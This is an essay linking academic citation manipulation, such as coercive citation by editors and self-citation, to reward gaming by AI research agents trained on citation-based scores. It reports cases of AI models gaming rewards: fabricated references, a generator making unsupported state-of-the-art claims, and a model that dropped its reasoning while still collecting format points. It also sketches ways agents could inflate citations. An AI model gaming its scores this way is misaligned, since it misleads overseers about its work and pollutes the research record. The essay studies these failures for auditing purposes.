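# Citation Manipulation in Science as a Model for Reward Gaming by AI Research Agents

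## Citations as a measure of credit, and what it means to game them

A citation is a reference in one scholarly work to another. Authors cite the results they draw on, and databases such as the Web of Science use reference lists to count how many later works cite each paper. Universities, funders and publishers judge people and journals by these counts. In response, some researchers, editors and journals have raised their counts by means other than better work. Bibliometricians, who study the scientific literature quantitatively, call this citation manipulation and have built statistical tests to catch it. Their record of it is newly useful because developers now train some AI research systems on citation-based scores, and people have already found many of the ways to inflate such scores.

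### Why authors cite

The sociologist Robert Merton held that scientists cite their peers mainly to give them credit. Social constructivists replied that authors also cite to persuade, because a well-chosen reference defends a claim against attack or lends it authority. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies and found that authors cite for both scientific and non-scientific reasons, and that only a small share of citations mark an important influence.

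Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references in their own papers had influenced their research choices, on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been much the same without the reference) to 5 (the reference motivated the whole project). Of 17,154 references, 54 per cent scored 1 or 2. Citation counts do carry information about influence, since a reference to a paper with 1,000 citations had a 15.6 per cent chance of marking a major influence, against 6.2 per cent for a paper with a single citation. But the counts also shape opinion. Papers in the lower half of their field got worse quality ratings from respondents who were shown the citation count first than from respondents who could not see it.

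Some motives for citing a paper have little to do with its content. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports that 64 survey respondents (32 per cent) thought it important to please a journal's editors by citing papers from that journal, and 19 (about 10 per cent) would cite people because they reviewed for a journal where the respondent hoped to publish. Researchers may add such references without being asked, though some editors do demand them.

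### From an index to a score

*Citation Indexes for Science* (Garfield, 1955) proposed the first citation index to lead readers from a paper to its critics, not to rank people. Writers kept citing disputed data without knowing of the criticism, and the index would show them who had cited each paper. The Science Citation Index followed in 1961. In *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor*, Garfield recalled that he and his colleague Irving Sher then devised the impact factor to help choose more journals for the index.

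Clarivate, the company that now publishes the impact factor, calculates it once a year. For 2025 the formula is:

impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024)

A few citations can change a small journal's score considerably and leave a large journal's unchanged, as two worked examples in Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) show. Clarivate excludes citations that involve retracted papers. A journal with 10 articles and reviews and 10 citations, two of them excluded, scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 instead of 1.0. A journal with 1,015 articles and reviews loses four of its 4,810 citations to the same rule and still scores 4.7.

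The impact factor's numerator includes citations to editorials and letters, but its denominator does not count the editorials and letters themselves. In a history of the measure, Archambault and Larivière describe how editors realised that they could change their journals' ratings by changing the kinds of document they published. They also report that the two-year window was chosen for convenience and had no empirical basis.

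The h-index does a similar job for individuals. Hirsch, a physicist, proposed it in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. Someone with five papers, cited 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 times, has an h of 4, because four papers have at least 4 citations and the fifth has only 3. A hundred more citations to the top paper would not change h, but one more to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth would raise it to 5. Hirsch noted that anyone padding their h with self-citations (citations to their own earlier work) would target the papers just short of the citations needed to raise it. He still thought self-citation distorted h much less than it distorted a total citation count.

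Hirsch meant the h-index to be used for hiring, promotion and grants. He suggested, "with large error bars", that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university, but he warned against relying on a single number for such decisions. Institutions have adopted measures of this kind widely but unevenly. Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. After weighting, 92 per cent of the policies used some quantitative measure of research output, with 62 per cent naming the number of publications and only 27 per cent naming citations.

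Citations also affect academic evaluations through the journal impact factor. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019), in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, searched 864 documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada, and found mentions of the impact factor or a close equivalent at 40 per cent of the research-intensive universities. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 63 per cent associated it with quality, although Garfield had said it was unfit for judging individuals. One institute at Loyola University multiplied a journal's impact factor by the number of citations to the candidate's paper. Under that rule, the same paper with 20 citations would score 40 in a journal with an impact factor of 2, and 120 in a journal with an impact factor of 6. McKiernan and colleagues point out that what committees do in private may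 differ from the written rules, but candidates can still use those rules to decide what to pursue.

### Why a count can stand for quality, and when it stops

A citation count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. It can stand for quality because researchers tend to cite the work they build on, and to build on work they find sound and useful. Citation counts combine thousands of these decisions into a judgement that no committee has time to make.

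Citation counts become a problem when people gain from the count itself. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original form of Goodhart's law in a 1975 article on British monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an anthropological article on the auditing of British universities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stressed that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, a point the popular version loses. Citations may correlate with quality among authors who have little to gain from one more citation, but that correlation may not survive once a promotion depends on it.

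*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. The mildest, called regressional, requires no misconduct, because selecting the most cited papers selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose a paper's citations equal its quality plus luck, and that quality and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A paper 4 units above average in citations would then have an expected quality only 2 units above average.

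Failure is "extremal" when the proxy reaches values outside the range where the original relationship was observed, as it might for an author with far more self-citations than any colleague. It is "causal" when someone changes the measure, or something between the measure and the goal, and so breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters test scores, which does not improve learning. Failure is "adversarial" when other people know which measure the evaluator uses and act on it for their own ends. Most citation manipulation is adversarial, because the candidate wants the post, whereas the committee wants good science. The manipulation usually works causally, by adding citations that did not result from anyone using the paper.

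### What counts as reward gaming

Machine-learning researchers have a formal account of the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system by giving it a numerical reward, and a policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the reward a developer can compute (the proxy) with the reward the developer really wants (the true reward). Write J for the total reward that a policy earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

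J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A score can be gamed if some change of behaviour raises it and makes the real outcome worse. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. In a citation version with invented numbers, a researcher has a month to spare. Checking an earlier result would add 3 units of scientific value and 2 citations, while persuading friends to insert references would add 10 citations and no scientific value.

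Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can adopt any policy, including randomised ones, then every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. With a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist. The safety of a score therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on how the developer wrote the score. Early improvement in the true reward does not show that a proxy is safe either. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together for a while, and then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

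Reward gaming is raising a score without the improvement the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. This is slightly wider than Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking, which requires the true outcome to get worse. Padding a reference list, for example, counts as gaming even though it may leave the science as good as before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers auditors a stricter and more practical test. It starts from a baseline policy under which proxy and true reward correlate, optimises for the proxy, and counts the result as hacking if the true reward falls below the baseline. A pipeline's operator could compare the papers it produces with the citation score switched off and then on, provided somebody can judge them by other means.

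Gaming is easy to confuse with error. A language model that cites a work that does not exist may simply have failed to recall the right one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to distinguish the two with 900 questions, some with a real but obscure source and others with no correct source. A model that cannot retrieve references should behave much the same on both kinds, whereas one whose training rewarded fabrication should behave differently. The pattern Naboulsi predicted did not appear. Models that had gone through post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model answers, did invent many more references when the prompt asked for sources, but obedience to the instruction could explain that. Naboulsi's verdict of "possibly, but not proven" seems right, because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that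 the reward is the cause.

Gaming a measure is different from deception, which requires believing one thing and reporting another. An editor who hides a citation agreement deceives people, but one who publishes more review articles because they attract citations may be gaming the impact factor openly. Similarly, a model can drift towards whatever its score favours without deceiving anyone.

There is nothing wrong with wanting citations. Authors write clearer titles, share their data and give talks, which brings citations by helping readers find and use the work. A rough test for gaming is whether the citing author would still have a reason to include the reference if nobody counted citations. The test leaves some cases unclear, because often only the citing author knows the answer.

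### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that does several steps of research, such as choosing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes one example, The AI Scientist, which does machine learning research, where the experiments run on a computer. The system proposes ideas and discards those too close to existing papers. It then writes and runs the code, drafts a manuscript, and passes it to an Automated Reviewer built from the same kind of language model. To choose references, it queries Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each candidate.

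The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* put the cost of a passable paper at about $140 and the time at under 15 hours. Lu and colleagues list inaccurate citations among the common failures, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier, which are a poor guide to how often a newer pipeline would make such errors.

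The Automated Reviewer scores papers for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. These scores are proxies, as citation counts are. On conference papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66 per cent, which matches human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it would have accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers. An agent that learned to score well with such a reviewer would have considerable scope to do so without writing better papers.

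### When a human case is a guide to an agent

Three things must match before a human case can predict an agent's behaviour: the reward, the available actions and the checks.

A journal editor gains when other people's papers cite the journal within the impact factor's two-year window. An agent that learns from a predicted citation count is rewarded as soon as the predictor returns a number, before anyone has read the paper. It can therefore raise its reward by including whatever features the predictor associates with well-cited work, without needing friendly citers. If the operator instead scores agents on citations from one another's papers in a shared archive, the agent's position is much closer to the editor's, and human cases of groups trading citations become relevant.

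People and AI research agents also have different ways to manipulate citations. An editor can withhold acceptance until the author adds references to the journal. The AI Scientist has no authors waiting on its decision, so it can't do this, but it does choose its own reference list, and a version with access to its own earlier papers could cite them. Writing dozens of papers to carry citations takes a person a lot of time or money, but it takes little of either for a system that finishes a paper in 15 hours.

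Clarivate removes citations that involve retracted papers, but its formula doesn't account for why an author cited something. A fabricated reference is almost useless to a human manipulator because no real paper or journal receives the credit. But an agent whose scorer counts references without looking them up gets the same reward for a fabricated reference as for a real one. Naboulsi notes that looking references up is the resource-intensive step, and that most training and evaluation pipelines skip it. Adding this step removes the reward for inventing references, but not the reward for citing real papers that don't belong.

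## Finding where citation credit enters an agent's score

Citation credit can enter an agent's score without appearing in the agent's instructions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that was prompted to propose research ideas with "high academic value and potential impact". A second model, prompted to pick the idea with the higher citation count, scored those proposals. An auditor who read only the first model's prompt would conclude that citations played no part. To find the credit, the auditor would have to trace the score back through every model that produces it and the data used to train those models.

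A score can target predicted citations, citations received, or the appearance of being well sourced. Predicted citations estimate how often later papers would cite an idea or a paper. Citations received are the references that later papers actually make. The appearance of being well sourced is a reviewer's impression of the paper's own reference list. An agent can raise its predicted citations or look well sourced by changing its own text, but citations received depend on other papers citing its work.

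### A judge trained on pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues wanted to teach a model "scientific taste", meaning the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measured impact in citations. They began with 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They paired papers from the same subcategory and a similar date, so that age and field would not decide which paper had more citations. If c_hi and c_lo are the higher and lower citation counts in a pair, they kept the pair only when

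c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8 and (c_hi − c_lo) ÷ c_hi ≥ 0.3.

A pair of papers with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, because the gap is 8 citations and 40 per cent of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations does not, because the gap is only 20 per cent. This filter left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

The next step was to train a judge by reinforcement learning. The judge received the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, wrote its reasoning and chose one. Its reward was 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Training raised the best judge's score from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, and a smaller one's from 58.1 to 77.3 per cent. The gains persisted on papers that appeared after the release of the models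 the judges started from, so the judges were not simply recalling which papers were famous.

The smaller judge then supplied the reward for the idea generator. Given the title and abstract of a well-cited paper, the generator wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven rivals that it beat:

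reward = comparisons won ÷ 7.

An idea that beat five rivals earned 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71. Training then made the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners. Because every comparison has exactly one winner, the average reward in a group of eight is always 28 ÷ (8 × 7) = 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a chart of average reward whether the ideas improved during training, and would have to save ideas from different stages and compare them with one another.

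After training, the larger of two generators beat its own earlier version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. Three other language models judged each comparison by majority vote, using the same question about citation counts. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from the citation pairs, the generator still won 73.0 per cent. So the citation data added 8.5 points, and most of the improvement over 50 per cent came from optimising for what a language model already expected people to cite. Tong and colleagues list as a limitation that nobody carried out the proposed research, so the win rates can't distinguish better ideas from abstracts that merely look citable.

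Some evidence suggests that the judge has learned more than citation habits. It also picked the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5 per cent of 611 pairs from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. But each pair matched a submission from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth, and telling those apart is probably much easier than choosing among eight ideas from one model. Those submissions also weren't written to score well with this judge, as the generator's ideas in effect were.

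### Citations per year as a reward

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, gave each paper a score of its own instead of comparing it with another. They took computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and divided each paper's citation count, c, by its age in years, a:

x = c ÷ a.

They sorted the results into five bins, labelled 0 to 4. A language model extracted two short texts from each paper, one stating the research goal and the other describing the idea without its results. From these texts, a reward model learned to predict the paper's bin. When the generator produces a new idea, the reward model predicts a label ŷ for it, and the reward is

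r = (ŷ ÷ 4) × 5.

| Bin | Citations per year | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or very low | up to 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 4 | 5 |

A five-year-old paper with 60 citations has x = 12, so its label is 2. A new idea earns 2.5 if the reward model gives it the same label. The reward stops rising at 40 citations a year, so the generator gains nothing extra by imitating the few papers that collect thousands.

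The reward model predicted the right bin 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5 without special training and about 20 per cent for random guessing. It was within one bin 90.6 per cent of the time, so most of its mistakes shift the reward by only 1.25.

Some of this accuracy probably comes from recognising popular topics. When Kale and colleagues tested simple classifiers that used only word frequencies, one given only the research goal was right 34.5 per cent of the time, and adding the idea raised that only to 36.2 per cent. An agent that chooses its own topic could therefore raise its predicted citations by moving to a fashionable one. Kale and colleagues prevent this by fixing the goal and comparing four ideas for it at a time. The generator that Tong and colleagues trained has more freedom, because its prompt allows "entirely new problems and approaches".

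Kale and colleagues raise a related objection to the earlier work, that a judge trained on papers with different goals may respond to topic popularity or to how an abstract phrases its results. Tong and colleagues partly answer this, because training still improved their judges on 245 pairs closely matched by topic. The judges must be using something besides the topic, but a generator trained against them could still exploit whatever that is.

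Reinforcement learning raised the share of ideas rated as impactful from 30.66 to 51.66 per cent. Three language models rated each idea by comparing it with a published one for the same goal, and the majority vote decided. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8 per cent of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9 per cent. All three models approved more ideas from the trained generator than from the original, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. These ratings don't show that anyone would cite the ideas.

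In one published example, the prompt told the generator not to call a method state-of-the-art or discuss expected results. Given a goal about detecting faked faces, the trained generator still wrote that its method would "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". Nobody had built or tested the method, but the raters marked the idea as impactful. The citation reward may not be the cause, because an earlier version of the generator, which had only learned to imitate published ideas, also broke the prompt's rules by comparing its method with previous work. An auditor could help settle the question by counting such claims in a few hundred ideas from before and after reinforcement learning.

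Kale and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse such systems to game academic incentives by producing ideas for their expected citations rather than their scientific value.

### Inflated counts in the training data

Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues both train on total citation counts, and neither team describes removing self-citations or manipulated citations. Suppose one paper has 30 citations, including 12 self-citations, and another has 20, including 2 self-citations. The pair passes both of Tong and colleagues' thresholds, and the judge learns to prefer the first paper, although each has 18 citations from other people. Self-citations can also move a paper near the edge of one of the five bins into the next. A five-year-old paper with 70 citations averages 14 a year and counts as medium, but one more self-citation a year would make it high.

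The damage depends on which papers have inflated counts. The judge receives titles, abstracts and dates but no author names, so it can learn from inflated counts only if the inflated papers share topics or wording. Scattered self-citations would mostly add noise. A group that trades citations within one narrow topic would do more harm, because that topic's vocabulary would then predict high counts.

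Tong and colleagues tested the judges on 541 pairs of papers. Both papers in each pair came from the same researcher, whose habit of self-citation would tend to inflate both citation counts. Training still improved the judges' performance on these pairs, so the judges had probably not just learned to recognise the work of heavy self-citers. However, the test does not correct the labels in the training data.

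Kale and colleagues removed about 32,000 review and survey papers because these summarise earlier work instead of proposing ideas. A useful side effect is that the generator can't learn from them that reviews attract citations, a pattern some journal editors have learned.

A score based on predicted citations leaves no citation network to inspect. Bibliometric tests look for suspicious patterns in who cites whom, such as one journal supplying most of another's citations, but a generated idea is an unpublished title and abstract that no paper has cited. An auditor can still examine the ideas, the judge's choices and the training data. The training labels come from a real citation network, which a developer could test for manipulation before training. But the training records that Tong and colleagues describe contain only each paper's citation total, so the developer would have to go back to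 a citation database to see where the citations came from.

Citation credit can also enter through a journal's reputation. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training AI evaluators on where papers were published and the prestige tier of each venue, without using citation counts for individual papers. If the tiers follow journal impact factors, a journal that inflates its impact factor also raises the reward for ideas that resemble its papers.

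### Repositories where agents cite one another

The citations an agent receives can become a target once it publishes where other agents read and cite its work. Several repositories now accept papers from agents, but their published designs mostly rely on signals other than citations.

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a server where groups of agents upload papers and search for earlier ones. The search ranks papers by how closely their text resembles the query, not by citations, so an agent could attract more readers by matching likely search terms. In one experiment, a group of agents wrote 40 papers on improving a language model's mathematics, and for each paper it could read five earlier agent papers and five from arXiv. The experiment measured success by accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, which rose from 70.2 to 78.2 per cent.

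*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform of the same name, where a paper needs "accept" votes from at least three of five AI reviewers. Users' likes and comments provide further feedback. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a newer platform that gives agents AI reviews, community comments and recommendations of related papers. Smaller servers for AI-generated papers, such as clawXiv, also exist. Before connecting an agent to any of these, an operator should find out how the server orders its listings and recommendations. If citations affect the order, well-cited papers will get more readers, and probably more citations as a result.

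Citation counts do affect an agent's standing in ASCollab, which Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built to search cancer data for promising findings (*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, 2025). Sixteen agents worked for 40 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a report, other agents reviewed it, and the best half of the reports entered a shared archive. The system then credited the papers and agents that the accepted reports cited. Each agent's public profile shows its citation count and number of accepted papers, and other agents can consult these profiles when looking for collaborators.

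This credit is reputation, not a training reward. Acceptance depends on review scores, and the reviewers do not know who wrote a report. A high citation count could still help an agent by attracting collaborators, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether agents chose partners that way.

The count would also be easy to inflate, because Liu and colleagues describe no rule against counting an agent's citations to its own papers. With eight acceptances a round, the average agent would have 20 accepted papers by the end. If each paper cited all of the agent's earlier ones, the agent would collect 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 self-citations and have an h-index of 10, which is within the range Hirsch thought might be typical for tenure. No agent is known to have done this, and an auditor could easily detect it, because the archive records which papers each report cites.

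### References that an agent writes

The references in an agent's paper give citation credit to other authors, but they also raise the agent's own score if a reviewer rewards a thorough-looking list. On aiXiv, the AI reviewers can search the literature and point out missing citations, and agents add the recommended references when they revise. This may fix a real omission, but an agent that needs the reviewers' votes has a reason to add whatever they suggest, whether or not its research used those papers.

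Such padding may have effects outside the system. Zhang and colleagues plan to give every accepted paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that citation databases use to track publications. If those databases index the papers, unnecessary references will raise real researchers' citation counts, even if the operator has never rewarded the agent for being cited.

ASCollab has stricter instructions for references, but its reviewers did not always enforce them. Liu and colleagues told the agents to cite only papers they had retrieved, to name the authors, and to explain how each paper supported the finding. They reproduce one accepted report on kidney cancer that lists four references, two to the agents' own archive and two to medical papers whose authors the report does not name. The list doesn't explain why any of the four is relevant. The agent that made the final comparison, which had no search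 tools, still ranked this report first of four and pointed to its "robust evidence". The references may all be sound, but the report received its high score without meeting the sourcing rules.

Rewards for the form of an answer can fail more completely than this. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could also earn up to 1 point for using the right format, which included a marked space for its reasoning. Partway through training, one version stopped writing reasoning but still collected the format points. When the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

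This was a training shortcut rather than citation inflation, because the reward depended on benchmark results, not on citations. A reward for including a reference list, or for its length, would invite the same kind of shortcut. Mule and colleagues got coherent reasoning from another version by first training it on a small set of worked explanations. With a different training algorithm, however, the explanations shrank again, sometimes to the claim that one idea was "more recent", although the model had no dates to base this on. Accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem, because the version that had stopped reasoning scored 72.7 per cent and the coherent one 71.4 per cent.

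## How editors and journals raised their own counts

An editor decides whether to publish a paper, so an author who needs the publication is in a weak position to refuse the editor's requests. Some editors have used this power to collect references to their own journals. Bibliometricians call this coercive citation, meaning pressure from an editor or reviewer to add references that the paper does not need. The author supplies the citations in return for acceptance, so the editor does not have to pay anyone or make an agreement with another journal.

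LSE (2012) quotes a letter from an editor of the medical journal *Leukemia* to an author whose paper was close to acceptance. The editor wrote, "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references", and asked for more references to the journal's articles. The quoted request did not mention any overlooked paper.

### How common these requests were

In 2012 the economist Allen Wilhite and the management researcher Eric Fong published a survey of the practice in the journal *Science*. They received about 6,700 replies from US academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business, and also examined 832 journals in those fields. *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) counted a request as coercive only if the editor gave no indication that the manuscript lacked references, suggested no particular articles, authors or body of work, and directed the author only to the editor's own journal. This definition rightly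 excludes editors who recommend a relevant paper from their own journal. It also excludes editors who name a few irrelevant ones, so the survey may have missed some cases.

The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations* reports that about 40 per cent of respondents knew of coercive citation and half of those, or about one in five overall, had experienced it. Masip (2012) adds in *Coercive citations in academic journals* that 86 per cent thought coercion inappropriate, yet 57 per cent would add superfluous references before submitting to a journal known for it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 43 per cent of respondents objected to the practice but would have gone along with it.

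An editor known for requesting extra references therefore doesn't always have to ask. Some authors include them in the manuscript they submit, and nothing in the correspondence shows why. The one-in-five figure doesn't capture this effect.

Respondents named 175 journals as coercive, and 49 respondents named the same one. *Coercive Self-Citation* compares this with an average of 55 articles per journal and infers that some journals coerced most of their authors. That does not follow, because the average may be far from that journal's own output, the requests could have been spread over several years, and some respondents may have named the journal because of what colleagues told them. According to UAH, Wilhite and Fong's university, one of the named journals emailed them to say that it had changed editors and that the practice would stop under the new one.

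### What the extra references do to an impact factor

Suppose a journal published 100 articles and reviews over the past two years. This year, other journals cite them 150 times and the journal itself cites them 50 times. The editor then persuades authors to add 100 more references to those articles and reviews.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and reviews | 100 | 100 |
| Citations from other journals | 150 | 150 |
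| Self-citations | 50 | 150 |
| Impact factor | 200 ÷ 100 = 2.0 | 300 ÷ 100 = 3.0 |
| Self-citation share | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% | 150 ÷ 300 = 50% |
| Impact factor without self-citations | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the journal publishes 50 papers a year, the editor needs only two extra references from each. In general, if a journal publishes N papers every year and each one adds r references to the journal's papers from the previous two years, then

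rise in impact factor = (r × N) ÷ 2N = r ÷ 2.

Each extra reference per paper adds half a point, whatever the journal's size, because a larger journal also has more authors to ask. Half a point matters much more in a field where a good journal scores 2 than in one where it scores 15.

The editor's manipulation in this example is easy to detect because half of the journal's citations now come from the journal itself. Comparing the impact factor with and without self-citations would also show that they account for the whole gain.

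### Which authors editors asked

In *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, Fong and Wilhite (2017) extended the survey to medicine, engineering and the natural sciences. They emailed more than 110,000 US academics in 18 disciplines and received about 12,000 replies. The answers about coercion in business and the social sciences came from a 2010 wave of the survey, some of which the *Science* article had already used. The larger survey shows how other fields compare, but it is not an independent check on the smaller one because their data overlap.

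Over 90 per cent of respondents thought coercion inappropriate, and 14.1 per cent had received a coercive request. The fields differed widely. After adjusting for rank, sex, publications and number of co-authors, Fong and Wilhite estimated that the odds of receiving a request were 3.9 times the average in marketing and only 0.2 times the average in mathematics. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

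Respondents in medicine were less likely than average to report any request, but in a second model, which counts requests, medicine had seven times the average rate. The second model includes about 2,600 fewer people, so missing answers may explain the reversal. Fong and Wilhite, however, describe both models as showing the same pattern.

Editors asked junior academics more often. An assistant professor's odds of receiving a request were 43 per cent higher than a full professor's, and an associate professor's were 21 per cent higher. If a full professor had a 12 per cent chance of receiving a request, an otherwise similar assistant professor would have about a 16 per cent chance.

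Papers with few authors also attracted more requests. Each additional co-author lowered the odds of a request by about 9 per cent, so the odds were about 38 per cent lower for a paper with six authors than for a paper with one. Some of this difference may come from how the survey asked the question. People who had received a request reported the number of authors on that paper, whereas everyone else reported the number on their most recently accepted paper. If author lists were growing over time, the second group's papers would tend to have more authors even if editors ignored the number of authors.

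The survey measured compliance only indirectly. It recorded whether authors had received a request and, separately, whether they would probably add unnecessary references before submitting to a journal with a reputation for demanding them. More than 40 per cent said they probably would. The odds of agreeing more strongly with that statement were 2.1 times as high for assistant professors as for full professors, and 1.6 times as high for people who had received a coercive request as for those who had not. Receiving a request may have made people more willing to pad their references, but people who were already willing may also pay closer attention to what editors want.

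Authors also pad their reference lists for reviewers who have not asked them to. In the same survey, 15 per cent said they skewed the references in grant proposals towards journals with high impact factors, even when those references were marginal to the proposal.

Respondents to Fong and Wilhite's survey named 612 journals, from a database of more than 16,000, as having coerced citations. Journals with a higher h-index (calculated for a journal as for a person) were more likely to be named, even among the top 30 in each discipline. Fong and Wilhite had expected low-ranked journals to coerce most, because they have less reputation to lose and need fewer citations to climb. Prestige may give editors more leverage over authors, or years of coercion may have raised the h-index itself. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

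About 10.5 per cent of those surveyed replied, so the 14.1 per cent figure could be much too high if people with a grievance were more likely to respond. Fong and Wilhite found almost no relationship between a discipline's level of manipulation and its response rate (a rank correlation of −0.18). This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out the same bias within each discipline. Full professors were overrepresented among those who replied, which would push the figure down because editors ask them for citations least often.

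### Why control over acceptance produces citations

Fong and Wilhite explain these patterns by assuming that editors weigh the drawbacks of a request against its benefits. Junior authors need publications to get tenure and have less standing to complain. When a paper has few authors, fewer people learn of the request. Competition can spread the practice through a discipline, because a journal that rises in the rankings pushes others down and gives their editors a reason to do the same.

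Whoever controls acceptance can extract citations from authors who need their papers accepted, and adding a reference takes almost no effort. The person who collects the citations doesn't have to persuade anyone that the cited work is good.

A research pipeline has the same weakness if one component can reject another's papers and also gains from the references it recommends. On aiXiv, AI reviewers can suggest missing citations to agents that need their votes. This may be harmless as long as the reviewers gain nothing from those citations. But if a developer rewarded a reviewer, or another agent trained with it, for citations received, the reviewer would be in the same position as the editor.

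Some restraints on human editors might be missing too. If editors avoid long author lists because they fear complaints, an agent that never complains is an easier target than a junior academic. Coercion leaves better evidence than most manipulation because editors put their requests in writing. An operator who saves the reviewers' messages could look for recommendations that repeatedly favour the same papers and check whether the agents ever refuse them.

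### A citation rule at a surgery journal

A journal can also write the request into its instructions, so that every author receives it. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions and research misconduct, describes such a rule at the *International Journal of Surgery* in *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026). The plastic surgeon Riaz Agha founded the journal in 2003 and still edits it. He and colleagues wrote reporting guidelines (checklists of what a paper should contain) for surgical case reports, case series and cohort studies. The journal published them, and it and its sister journals instructed authors to name and cite the relevant one.

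In 2022 a researcher in Indonesia submitted a case report to a sister journal, *Annals of Medicine and Surgery*. Agha asked for several changes, including a reference to his own guideline for case reports. The researcher thanked him and added the reference.

Agha and colleagues updated their guidelines every two years, so each new edition replaced one that was about to leave the impact factor's two-year window.

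Lokman Meho, a bibliometrician who helped Retraction Watch with the analysis, found that three guideline papers received 1,185 citations in 2022. Those citations accounted for 3.4 points of the journal's impact factor of 15.3, which implies that the total was divided by about 350 articles and reviews. Without them, the journal would have scored 11.9. The leading journal in the field, *JAMA Surgery*, scored 16.9.

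The 3.4 points are a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Some authors would have cited the guidelines voluntarily, which makes the estimate too high. It also leaves out guidelines by other groups that appeared in several journals at once, for which Agha asked authors to cite the version in his journal. Two reviews about COVID-19 by Agha and colleagues had a larger effect on that year's score than the rule did, adding another five points.

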